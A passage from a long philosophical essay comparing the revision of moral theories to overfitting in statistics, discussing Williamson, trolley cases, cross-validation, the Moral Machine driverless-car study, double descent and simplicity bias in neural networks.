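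Williamson describes a similar history in the theory of knowledge. When a definition was too weak, philosophers added a further condition, and when it was too strong they added an alternative. A change that solved one problem often created another. He compares this to ancient astronomers adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' orbits whenever an observation didn't fit. He thinks the endless revisions felt like progress to the people making them because each one seemed to reveal more of an ordinary concept's hidden complexity.

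The trolley principles partly fit this description. They became harder to state, and each needs technical notions that leave room for adjustment. One of the verdicts they all had to match is also in doubt. Thomson, who had done much to develop these principles, changed her mind after some thirty years and argued in *Turning the Trolley* (2008) that the bystander may not throw the switch. She reasoned that someone who wouldn't give up his own life to save the five has no business making a stranger give up his. The verdict she rejected was also the one that changed the most with the order of the cases in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

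A defender of the search can answer that the principles did more than accommodate exceptions. Foot's distinction between harming and failing to help applies well beyond trams, to euthanasia and foreign aid for example. The distinction may still be part of the truth, even though it was a mistake to expect it to settle Switch by itself.

### Exceptions that earn their place

Some exceptions improve a theory. The principle "do not cut people open" conflicts with the judgment that surgeons may operate. Adding "unless they consent" removes the conflict and explains why a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. Although the clause was added to handle surgery, it also gives sensible verdicts on tattoos, boxing and blood donation, and it distinguishes sex from rape.

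Other exceptions are needed because moral reasons don't always add up. Williamson suggests that people combine reasons with a weighing heuristic, as if they were putting lumps of metal on a scale. In his example of how this can fail, someone draws a number from 1 to 12, and you have to guess whether it is even. One reliable informant tells you that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, which makes "even" 75% likely. Another tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which also makes "even" 75% likely. Together they show that the number is 7, which is odd.

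He also gives a moral example. A court that treats discrimination against a black woman as the sum of discrimination for being black and discrimination for being a woman may do her a serious injustice. A firm might hire black men for its factory and white women for its offices, but never hire black women. A court that looks separately for bias against black people and bias against women may find neither. Its rule needs a further clause about the combination. Statisticians call the corresponding term in a model an interaction, and they are right to include it when the effect is real, even though it adds a parameter.

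Williamson's favorite example of a parameter worth adding comes from logic. Between 1959 and 1963, Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the models that logicians used for words like "necessarily". Williamson notes in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that these models were soon used in linguistics, computer science and economics. He contrasts Kripke's addition with later theories that draw still finer distinctions of meaning. Philosophers have worked on these theories for more than three decades, mostly in response to apparent counterexamples, without establishing a common framework.

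Someone might object that a true moral exception isn't adjustable, because it could not have been otherwise. Kit Fine makes a similar point in defense of a theory that Williamson accuses of overfitting. Fine thinks one component of the theory is more like the speed of light than an adjustable parameter. Williamson replies that a theorist who doesn't know a quantity can keep revising her guess about it, even if it is fixed in reality. Similarly, even if the correct moral exceptions are necessary truths, a philosopher who doesn't know them can keep changing her list to suit each new case.

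### Narrowing the theory or leaving the conflict open

A theory can also be useful without covering everything. Powers points out that the Standard Model of particle physics leaves out gravity, and physicists still count it as an enormous success. Robert Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) similarly limits the scope of utilitarianism, defending it as a guide for public officials rather than for private individuals. An official considering a rule that lets hospitals kill patients for their organs has to expect everyone to know about it, so the utilitarian verdict is against the rule. But the limited theory no longer gives the individual doctor any guidance.

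The bit counts used to compare theories A, B and C also show when a theory should give no verdict. A silent theory predicts a judgment no better than a coin toss does. If 5% of judgments are wrong, recording a judgment takes about 0.9 more bits when the theory is silent than when it matches the judgment, and about 4.2 more bits when it conflicts with the judgment than when it matches. So if the theory conflicts with fewer than about 22% of the judgments in some area, it should keep its verdicts there. If it conflicts with more than about 78%, a clause that reverses its verdicts does better, and between these figures silence is best. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to state the clause that marks off the area, and there may be many of them. A clause such as "This theory does not apply to footbridges or hospitals" is also as ad hoc as an exception for those cases.

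A philosopher can instead suspend judgment, leaving the theory as it is but doubting whether it is true. Scientists often do something similar. Following Thomas Kuhn, Williamson notes that they may treat an apparent counterexample to an accepted theory as an anomaly they hope to resolve eventually, unless a rival theory explains it along with everything else.

A reader's comment on Leiter's blog post *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) describes a more cautious attitude. A geometer who knows only Euclid's geometry may doubt its postulate about parallel lines. Since she has no alternative, perhaps she should neither accept the postulate nor invent a patch, but stay agnostic until she has worked out a geometry without it. This seems reasonable for theorists, but a doctor with six patients can't stay agnostic about what to do. He can still be quite sure that he shouldn't kill anyone, even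 if he is unsure about utilitarianism.

### Explaining a judgment away

Accepting an unwelcome verdict is much easier to defend if the intuition against it has a cause unrelated to its truth. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Areas linked to emotion were more active when the harm was "up close and personal", as in Footbridge, than in cases like Switch. Greene later argued that quick emotional reactions produce most judgments that forbid an act despite its good results, while slower reasoning tends to produce consequentialist judgments.

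Peter Singer used these findings in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). For most of human history people could kill each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Evolution could therefore have given us a strong aversion to pushing someone to his death, but not to throwing a switch. Singer thinks that how long a method of killing has existed is morally irrelevant. If that is why the two cases feel different, the feeling is no evidence of a moral difference, and we can trust the simpler thought that five deaths are worse than one.

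Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He argued that the best version of the argument has two premises: our reactions to personal dilemmas respond to certain features of them, and those features are morally irrelevant. The scans could support only the first. The second is a moral judgment that people reach without experiments, and the argument depends mostly on it. Berker also doubted that "personal" picks out the right cases. In one of Kamm's examples, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable around to move them to safety, but it will crush a bystander. The push is up close and personal, but Kamm thinks it is permissible.

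Berker shows that the argument needs a moral premise, but nearly everyone may accept that premise. Few people think that physical contact in itself makes a killing worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings of Drop linked half of the gap between Footbridge and Switch to contact. If contact doesn't make a killing worse, a theorist can discount that half without brain scans. The other half remains, and contact explains little about Transplant, where most people would probably still object if the doctor killed his patient by pressing a button.

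Nye (2015) argues in *Directly Plausible Principles* that we can't use evolution alone to decide which moral judgments to distrust. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer distrust moral judgments that helped our ancestors to reproduce, but not those that arose as by-products. Following an objection by Kelby Mason, Nye points out that eyesight also helped our ancestors to reproduce, and we trust it because it helped by being accurate. An adaptive moral judgment is suspicious only if we can explain it without assuming that it is true. But the simplest explanations of by-product judgments don't assume that those judgments are true either, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument would discredit every moral judgment, including the judgment that suffering is bad.

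Nye still thinks that an evolutionary explanation should worry us when we can't find a plausible principle behind an intuition. He holds that a conflict with intuitions about cases is never, on its own, a reason to reject a principle that remains plausible once we fully understand it. On his view, cases can only suggest principles or illustrate what they mean. This is close to the most extreme form of bullet-biting, but it may differ less from ordinary practice than it seems to. Someone who finds utilitarianism less plausible after learning from Transplant what it permits has let a case count against the principle, even if they say the case only clarified it.

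In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Michael Huemer proposed relying most on the intuitions that are least open to bias from emotion, culture and evolution. He thought that these included formal principles, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. It is hard to see how evolution or culture would lead people to believe this if it were false. But Huemer warned that people tend to overgeneralize, so abstract intuitions can also be mistaken. Formal principles also don't specify what is good, so they can't settle Transplant without intuitions that are more open to bias.

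### The dispute over Williamson

Williamson is unusually willing to discount apparent counterexamples, which he says can be like fool's gold. Greco (2025), reviewing *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls him a "paradigmatic bullet biter". The best-known unwelcome conclusion he accepts is that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not being bald.

Greco defends this attitude by arguing that a theory flexible enough to match every judgment explains none of them. His example is a standard model that represents a person's beliefs as a set of possibilities. Someone who hears that a die landed on a prime number is left with 2, 3 and 5, each with a probability of one in three, and the model implies which bets she will accept. But it can't represent someone who wonders whether 4 is prime. A theorist can fix this by doubling the possibilities, so that each number is prime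 in one version and not in the other. The new model can represent this uncertainty, but learning that the number is prime no longer implies anything about which number it is.

Williamson sets conditions for dismissing a judgment. He thinks anyone who wants to rescue the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would have to identify the heuristic that misleads us about Gettier cases, give independent evidence that we use it, and show how it produces the verdict. They would also have to explain why the word "know" refers to justified true belief rather than to something that fits our use of the word better. He knows of no promising attempt to do this.

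A utilitarian who wants to dismiss the common verdict on Footbridge has made some progress on these conditions. The suspected heuristic is an aversion to using force on someone at close range. Drop is independent evidence that people have this aversion, but it accounts for only part of the verdict. The utilitarian has hardly begun to meet the last condition, which requires explaining why "wrong" refers to failing to maximize well-being when so many people use the word differently.

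Several readers who discussed Greco's review on Leiter's blog think Williamson discounts too much. One objects that linguists correct slips of the tongue but treat a robust pattern of use as something a theory must explain, whereas Williamson labels some robust patterns as mistakes. This objection is serious for language, because how people use a word helps determine what it means. It has less force in ethics if moral realism is true, since a whole society can be wrong about slavery but can hardly be wrong about what "bachelor" means.

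Another of these readers sees a conflict between Williamson's later book and his earlier work. In the earlier work, Williamson held that our evidence consists of what we know, and so is never false. The later book discusses "data", which can be false. The reader doubts that the distinction between evidence and data plays any role in science or ordinary life, but it matters a great deal for bullet biting. If we *know* that it is wrong for the doctor to kill his patient, this is evidence, and any theory that implies otherwise is false. If it only seems wrong to us, a good enough theory could outweigh that. Smart and his critics disagree about which is the case, and curve fitting can't settle the disagreement, because it starts from readings that everyone already regards as fallible.

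### Three tests

Before accepting an unwelcome verdict or adding an exception, a theorist can ask whether there is an independent explanation of the judgment that conflicts with the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, calculated its position, and found Neptune there in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's irregular orbit but never found the planet, and Newton's theory proved to be at fault. An explanation of a moral judgment should likewise predict something that we can check without assuming the theory. The suggestion that people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they prefer the life they have passes this test, because it predicts that many people already in the machine would stay.

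It also matters how many unrelated judgments the theory conflicts with. Act utilitarianism conflicts with common verdicts on Transplant and on the sheriff who frames an innocent man. It also conflicts with the beliefs that parents may favor their own children, that a promise to a dying friend binds even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and that people may keep some money that would help strangers more. An aversion to close-range violence might partly explain the verdict on Transplant, but it has nothing to do with promises. The utilitarian has to explain away each judgment separately or find a general explanation that doesn't also discredit her own principle. A single explanation may be enough for a theory that conflicts only with verdicts on twenty variations of Footbridge.

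If the theorist decides to add a clause, she should check whether it gives correct verdicts on cases she wasn't thinking about. Nye describes a slaveholder who beats a woman with a mild intellectual disability and claims that her lesser intelligence makes her pain matter less. Stated generally, his clause implies that Isaac Newton would have had less reason not to beat the slaveholder's own daughter, since she was also less intelligent than Newton. The slaveholder will not accept that, and he can avoid it only by adding another exception.

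## Testing a theory on new cases, and where the statistical comparison fails

Checking a clause in a moral theory against cases its inventor wasn't thinking about is an informal version of a standard statistical test. A statistician sets some data aside, fits a model to the rest, and then scores the model on the held-out data. A parameter that only captured errors in the data used for fitting usually won't improve that score.

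### Held-out cases and cross-validation

A model fitted to millions of data points loses little accuracy when a fifth of them are held out for testing. With 40 points it loses a lot, because it can't learn from the cases held out. *Cross-validation* reduces this loss. The statistician divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has served once as the test. In the extreme version, each part is a single data point.

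The table shows the extreme version applied to the five readings (3, 3, 7, 7 and 11 at x = 1 to 5) used to compare the flat line, the straight line and the polynomial.

| Curve | Average miss when it uses all five readings | Average miss on a reading left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 2.56 | 3.20 |
| Straight line | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Polynomial through every reading it uses | 0 | 8.53 |

The polynomial fits the full set of readings best but is worst at predicting readings left out of the fit. For example, when fitted without the reading at x = 5, it passes exactly through the other four but predicts −5 at x = 5, where the reading is 11. The straight line predicts best. We can learn this without knowing the true relation, so the test looks attractive for ethics.

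Cross-validation tests the method used to build a theory as well as the finished theory. Theory C, in the earlier example, matched all 40 judgments with 13 clauses. To cross-validate it, a philosopher would have to remove one judgment, rebuild the theory from the other 39, check whether the result matched the removed judgment, and repeat this for each judgment. If C contains an exception only because of one judgment, the theory rebuilt without that judgment would lack the exception. If most of C's extra clauses are like this, the rebuilt theories would not match all the removed judgments.

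Philosophers already do something similar when they invent counterexamples. Beckstead thinks a counterexample is strongest when the theory's supporters did not intend the implication, when the case is very different from those they had considered, and when people have firm opinions about it. His example is Derek Parfit's objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average level of well-being. In Hell One, some people exist and suffer greatly. In Hell Two, many more people exist and suffer slightly less. The average is higher in Hell Two, so the theory implies that Hell Two is better. Beckstead suggests that people liked the theory because they were thinking about trade-offs between the number and quality of good lives. The theory failed on new cases in which the lives were full of suffering.

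### Fifteen million judgments about driverless cars

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people from more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions about what a driverless car should do when it has to kill one group or another. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

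They began with simple choice models, which add up a value for each group and predict that people will tend to save the group with the higher value. Their "utilitarian" model gives a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. Their "deontological" model has only two principles, one against making the car swerve and one against saving people who are crossing illegally. A hybrid of the two has 22 parameters. For comparison, they trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information. They fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and scored it on the rest, repeating this for five different splits. They split the data by dilemma rather than by individual decision, so no model was fitted to other people's answers to the dilemmas it was tested on.

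The choice models did well even with little data. The network did badly on small datasets and overtook them only when the dataset became large. Agrawal and colleagues took this as a sign that the hybrid choice model was missing real patterns, and looked for the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's.

They had a reason for comparing the hybrid with the network and not directly with people's answers. Let f be the true pattern in people's choices, g the simple model's prediction, and y the recorded answer, which is f plus noise with variance σ². Then, on average,

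(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ².

The gap between model and data combines the model's errors with noise in the data, and the largest gaps in a huge dataset are mostly noise. A network trained on enough data can be closer to the underlying function f than the answers are.

In one dilemma, a car is heading toward a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and a dog and three cats are in the other lane. More than 99% of 649 participants were recorded as choosing to kill the humans, compared with between 11.3% and 25.5% in 44 similar dilemmas. The hybrid and the network both predicted less than 20%. A philosopher who trusted the data would have added a clause to accommodate the result, but Agrawal and colleagues treat it as noise. Chance variation among 649 people could not produce a gap that large, so a fault in how the site presented or recorded the dilemma seems more likely.

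Most of the largest disagreements between the hybrid and the network concerned humans and animals. The hybrid often predicted that people would kill a human who was crossing illegally to spare an animal, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value. So the researchers added a principle that favors humans over animals. They then noticed a similar pattern with age and added a principle that favors the young. The Moral Machine's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas, including these two, and the researchers added the other four: more people against fewer, women against men, fit people against fat people, and high social status against low. Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and then combinations of contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's lane.

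| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Together, the additions raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but little more improvement was possible because people disagree about many of the dilemmas. Even a table listing the majority's answer to every dilemma matches only 80.4% of decisions when tested on the same data used to build it.

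Neither AIC nor ordinary significance tests would have helped much here. The network beat the hybrid on AIC despite having about 150 times as many parameters, because AIC's penalty of two points per parameter is tiny compared with differences in fit that add up over millions of judgments.

Agrawal and colleagues decided when to stop by comparing scores on the held-out dilemmas, so those dilemmas had some influence on the final model. They warned that this kind of exploration can overfit, and ran three preregistered experiments with new participants, publishing their predictions in advance. When choosing between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. They were more lenient toward children who crossed illegally on their own than toward children who did so with an adult, though one of the four predicted effects was not significant. In the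 last experiment, all eight predictions succeeded, and when there was no crossing signal, people gave the benefit of the doubt to women and athletes but not to men and large people.

The method did not spread quickly. According to *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), researchers need a large dataset to train the predictive model, and patterns in the disagreements are hard to spot. The paper addresses both problems, partly by using Centaur, a model already trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, instead of training a new network for every task. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) combines large language models with probabilistic clustering, a statistical way of sorting items into groups, to learn interpretable moral contexts from human data.

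The accuracy scores of the Moral Machine models measure how well each model predicts people's judgments, not whether those judgments are right. The final choice model is more accurate partly because it treats sex, fitness and social status as reasons to save one person over another. It also needed a separate feature for dilemmas with criminals and animals, because participants did not give criminals the protection they gave other humans, which Agrawal and colleagues call dehumanization. A model that reproduces this attitude scores better on a held-out test because the people who supplied the test judgments shared it.

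### No independent check on the verdicts

A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but Powers points out that someone with a theory about when to turn the trolley has no comparable way to find out that it has failed. She therefore doubts that scientists' usual defenses against overfitting will work in ethics. She also finds it unclear which cases philosophers should hold back for testing, and whether they have enough good data to spare any.

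Someone can accept Beckstead's view that curve fitting applies literally to ethics and still agree with Powers that a good score on held-out judgments doesn't show that a moral theory is correct. The two are discussing different parts of the method. Beckstead means the rule for updating confidence in a theory. He notes that some treatments of curve fitting aim to predict observations, such as measured heights, whereas he aims at true values, such as real heights. A held-out test scores predictions of observations. To draw conclusions about true values, he relies on a separate account of the errors in the observations.

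Defenders of the comparison can reply that scientists have often worked without an independent check. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers to trust but had no true temperatures to check them against, so he compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. Moral judgments can correct each other in a similar way. Beckstead imagines a judgment that comes from a process that is right 60% of the time. On that evidence alone, no one should be more than 40% confident in a theory that conflicts with the judgment. But if the theory fits a lot of other evidence and no comparable rival does, the judgment may become much less likely to be true.

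This reply works for noise, but thermometers that all err in the same way will also agree. Physicists later tied temperature to heat and work, which gave them an independent check. Ethics has no check that is as widely accepted. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, avoided the problem by simulating populations of Moral Machine participants. They found that deep networks predicted the simulated decisions better than a standard statistical model when that model's assumptions did not match the population. Researchers can say exactly which assumptions are false in a simulation because they choose how the judgments arise, but nobody can do that for real moral judgments. This severely limits the statistical comparison, because held-out cases can expose a theory that has fitted noise but not one that has fitted a prejudice shared by everyone who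 judged the cases.

Scientists also look for overfitting by checking whether a model disagrees with most of its rivals. Powers thinks this doesn't help in ethics, because moral theories mostly agree about easy cases such as breaking promises, and philosophers want to settle the hard ones. It would be silly to conclude that harming one person to save many is right because most theories imply it. The agreement would mean more if philosophers had built the theories from separate evidence, but they have usually fitted them to the same famous cases.

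### Cases chosen to cause trouble

Held-out testing works best when the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, but philosophers usually invent cases because they expect a theory to fail on them. The literature on moral responsibility is full of *Frankfurt cases*, in which somebody seems to act freely but could not have done otherwise, often because of a hidden backup device that never has to intervene. Philosophers use them to challenge the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Powers sees the same growth of elaborate cases in work on self-defense.

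Published counterexamples make a poor basis for an error rate. Suppose a theory matches 95% of judgments across 200 situations, and a critic publishes the ten on which it fails. Readers see the theory fail in every published case. Someone who adds ten clauses in response may fix those cases but make the theory wrong on many of the other 190.

The best reply to the worry that philosophers select their cases is that scientists also choose their data. An engineer tests a bridge design with the heaviest loads because ordinary traffic would reveal little, and nobody objects that such loads are rare. A hard case can likewise show that a principle has exceptions, but not how often it fails. To estimate that, philosophers would need to draw cases from a list written before they knew what the theories implied. The Moral Machine came close to this by combining its characters and signals into millions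 of dilemmas, though all involved car crashes. So the selection of cases only makes fit harder to calculate, though it does mean that a count of published counterexamples is nearly worthless as a measure of fit.

### Judgments that change with the theory

Unlike the readings of Regnault's thermometers, a person's moral judgments can change with her theoretical views. Reflective equilibrium tells people to let this happen. A utilitarian who has spent years defending the push in Footbridge may no longer feel that anything is wrong with it. If she then tests utilitarianism on her own judgments, the theory will probably score well because those judgments have moved toward it.

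She could avoid this by writing down her verdicts before she builds the theory, or by asking people who have never heard of it. Physicists do something like this when they hide part of their data from themselves until they have settled on the analysis. Visitors to the Moral Machine had never seen the models that Agrawal and colleagues later fitted to their answers.

But the utilitarian may say that her judgment has improved. An experienced radiologist sees tumors that a student misses, and nobody would check her readings against the ones she made in her first year. If studying ethics trains moral judgment in the same way, the utilitarian's old verdicts and the verdicts of strangers are worse data than her current ones. Biopsies can show whether a radiologist has improved, but the utilitarian has no such independent check, so a critic can describe the same change as indoctrination.

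This disanalogy rules out one use of the comparison. When someone reaches reflective equilibrium, the agreement between her principles and her judgments is not evidence for the principles, because she revised both until they agreed. A theory can still be tested against judgments recorded beforehand or made by other people, but anyone who thinks moral training improves judgment will give those tests less weight.

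### Intuitions about principles

People have intuitions about moral principles as well as about cases, and the two can conflict, whereas people looking at a graph have no intuitions about which equation is true. Nye, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, imagines an English aristocrat who beats his peasants for trivial reasons but treats other aristocrats with great care. His judgments fit the principle that the reasons against beating someone are weaker if that person isn't a gentleman. When a friend asks him what being a gentleman amounts to, he admits that it is a matter of parents, education and manners. He can then see that none of these has much to do with whether it is wrong to hurt someone.

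Cross-validation would not have helped the aristocrat, because the same prejudice shaped all his verdicts. Nye concludes that looking for the best trade-off between simplicity and fit removes only the judgments that are out of line with the rest, and leaves in place whatever influences all of them.

Beckstead can answer that intuitions about principles are also data, since his table counts them among the observations. Similarly, a scientist who plots people's marathon times against their triathlon times knows in advance that the curve should slope upward, because good runners tend to do better at both. On this view, the aristocrat's second thoughts would count as a strong observation against his principle. The disanalogy would make the calculation harder, because we would have to estimate how reliable intuitions about principles are without counting the same intuition twice, once in the prior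 and once as an observation.

Nye goes further, holding that a conflict with cases is never in itself a reason to reject a principle. If he is right, fit to case judgments is no evidence at all, and the comparison with curve fitting fails. His view seems too strong. Parfit's two hells example counts against average utilitarianism mainly because the theory implies something that people were already sure was false, and it is hard to see why their certainty should not be evidence.

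### Few cases and many theories

Agrawal and colleagues had millions of decisions to hold out for testing. A philosopher who has 40 judgments and sets aside a fifth has eight to test on. A theory that matches 75% of judgments, as theory A did, has a 10% chance of matching all eight. A theory that matches 95% has a 34% chance of missing at least one, so the worse theory will sometimes score higher on the test.

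The number of rival theories makes this worse. If 20 philosophers each propose a theory that predicts people's verdicts no better than a coin toss, there is about an even chance that at least one theory will match seven or more of the eight. If only that theory is published, it will look like a success. These calculations also assume that the eight cases are independent, which would not be true of eight versions of Footbridge.

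More cases would solve most of this, and they are easy to invent. Powers's preferred recipes, such as "someone can harm one person to save many", could supply hundreds. Collecting careful judgments about the cases, and making sure that they differ in more than superficial details, takes more work. But statisticians in medicine often have small samples too, and they respond by relying more on simple models and prior knowledge. Moral philosophers should probably do the same, since the choice models performed well on small samples of the Moral Machine data. A shortage of cases makes the statistics harder, but it is no reason to think that the method is wrong.

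### Explaining and justifying

The final choice model and the neural network both predicted 76.8% of the held-out decisions, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Agrawal and colleagues preferred the choice model because they wanted to explain people's judgments, and a reader can see which principles it contains and how much each one counts. A network with thousands of weights didn't explain those judgments by itself.

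Moral philosophers want more than accurate predictions of people's judgments. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, warns that a model that is easy to interpret doesn't necessarily decide as people do. It adds that fixed models leave out the justifications people give when they discuss a case. Even a perfect account of how people decide wouldn't show that their decisions are justified. For example, the lower weight on criminals explains why participants saved the dog, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to.

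Powers replies that prediction and explanation help each other. If a model's predictions match the moral facts, we can rule out any moral laws that would produce different facts, which narrows the search for the true ones. This is right, but a test on people's judgments can't establish that the predictions match the facts. Accuracy also can't decide between theories that agree on every case, such as a theory with a clause about means and its consequentialized version. A theory that keeps failing on new cases is doubtful however well it explains the old ones, but when two theories predict equally well, the choice between them depends on their justifications.

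## Flexible models that fit their errors and still predict well

Statistics textbooks have long warned that a model with no errors on its training data "will typically generalize poorly". Modern neural networks are often an exception. A neural network computes its predictions using adjustable numbers called weights, and it may have far more weights than training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in a standard collection. Networks were flexible enough to learn nearly all of these labels, although there was no pattern to find. Trained on the correct labels, the same networks predicted the labels of new images well, unlike the polynomial that passes through every reading.

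If a moral theory could do the same, it might match every judgment about particular cases, including the mistaken ones, and still give good verdicts on new cases. The objection that a theory has too many exceptions would then be much weaker.

### Error that falls, rises and falls again

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model adds up N randomly chosen waves, and training sets only the weight of each wave. As N grew from a small number, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as the usual account of underfitting and overfitting predicts. At N = 10,000, the model had just enough waves to fit every training image but was useless for classifying new ones.

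With still more waves, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest error of the small models. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern *double descent*. They also found it in neural networks and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

How well a model that fits its data exactly will predict depends on which exact fit is chosen. With just enough waves to fit all the data, there is essentially one exact fit, and it usually requires huge weights that make the function swing wildly between data points. With more waves than data points, there are many exact fits, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights. In a small illustration, they fitted ten points exactly, and increasing the number of random components from 40 to 4,000 reduced the overall size of the weights from about 695 to 159 and made the curve smoother.

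The polynomial that predicts 43 where the truth is 12 has five adjustable numbers for five readings, which is exactly the intermediate level of flexibility where prediction is poor. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) shows that a much more flexible model can predict well. It compares polynomials whose highest powers are 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 on data from a cubic curve, and only the ones with 3 and 1,000 predict well.

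Researchers had seen double descent long before 2018. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that Nakkiran and colleagues later studied it prominently in deep networks. There is some dispute about what it means. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Curth and colleagues (2023) argued that for several of Belkin's methods, error follows the ordinary U-shape, with no second fall, if one counts the *effective* number of parameters. Curth and colleagues did not examine deep learning.

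### How memorized noise can do little harm

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of features. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a weighted sum that fits noisy data exactly predicts nearly as well as the best possible one. They assumed more features than data points and, like Belkin and colleagues, chose the exact fit with the smallest weights.

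Their answer depends on how much the data vary in different directions, where a direction is a feature or a combination of features. A strong direction is one in which the data vary a lot. Let n be the number of data points and σ² the variance of the noise. Up to constant factors, memorizing the noise adds this much to the squared error on new data:

σ² × (k/n + n/R).

Here k is the number of strong directions, defined as the smallest number we must set aside for the sum of the remaining variances, divided by the largest of them, to be at least a constant times n. R is the effective number of weak directions, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. If they are all equally weak, R is their number. So k must be far smaller than n, the number of data points, and R far larger. The total variance divided by the variance of the strongest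 direction must also be small compared with n, or the fit will distort the real pattern.

Suppose there are 100 data points, one strong direction of variance 1, and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001. Then k = 1 and R = 10,000, and the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000, or 2% of the noise variance. The model fits every error in its data but loses almost no predictive accuracy.

The first 1% is the usual error from estimating one number from 100 noisy points. The second comes from the 10,000 weak features, which the model uses to fit the noise. Together, these features give each data point something like a fingerprint. The overlap between two different points' fingerprints is typically about 1% of a fingerprint's overlap with itself, so when the model uses a point's fingerprint to absorb that point's error, only about 1% of the error carries over to any new point. The errors carried over from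 the 100 points, some positive and some negative, mostly cancel, and their sum has a variance of 100 × 0.01² = 1% of the noise variance.

Changing the numbers shows why the conditions matter. With 1,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, the fingerprints overlap more, and the second term rises from 1% to 10%. With 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, the noise does little harm, but the weak features have a total variance of 100. The model uses them to explain much of the real pattern as well, and recovers only about half of the strong feature's true effect. The same thing happens in the original example with only ten data points.

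### Simplicity bias

Neural networks are more complicated than linear regression, and nobody has a complete explanation of why they predict so well. One leading proposal is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions among the many that fit the training data.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) looked for this tendency in untrained networks. According to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), they set the weights at random and recorded which function each network computed. They used Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Random weights produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

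A moral theory could take this form too. The seven inputs might record whether an act kills somebody, whether the victim consented, whether it saves more lives than it takes, and so on. The theory would assign "wrong" or "permissible" to each of the 128 kinds of case.

To test whether networks predict well because of their simplicity bias, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the strength of the bias. In one type of network, the bias gets weaker if the random starting weights are more spread out. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse. When it was very complicated, all the networks did badly. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the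 64 training cases did no better than chance, since 2⁶⁴ functions fit those cases and most of them predict the other 64 badly.

The bias toward simplicity has to be about the right strength. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible functions. In the networks that predicted well, it also roughly halved the probability of any particular function, so the two effects canceled. The networks with the weaker bias still usually found complicated functions because there were so many of them, even though the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. A philosopher with a mild preference for simple theories might have the same trouble if she can invent enough complicated ones.

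Wilson points to evidence that the bias doesn't come mainly from the training method. Chiang and colleagues (2022) found that guessing weights at random until a set fitted the data was competitive with ordinary training. More recent work connects the bias to measures of complexity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small already amounts to a very strong preference for functions that a short computer program can produce. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026), Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues present evidence from networks with two-valued weights for the related idea that learning is a form of compression.

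*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias toward simple functions helps only if the true pattern is simple, and will probably do harm when the data are closer to random. The networks therefore provide no independent evidence that morality is simple. They show that a preference for simplicity can work well on problems where simple patterns exist.

### Whether older theory already covers these results

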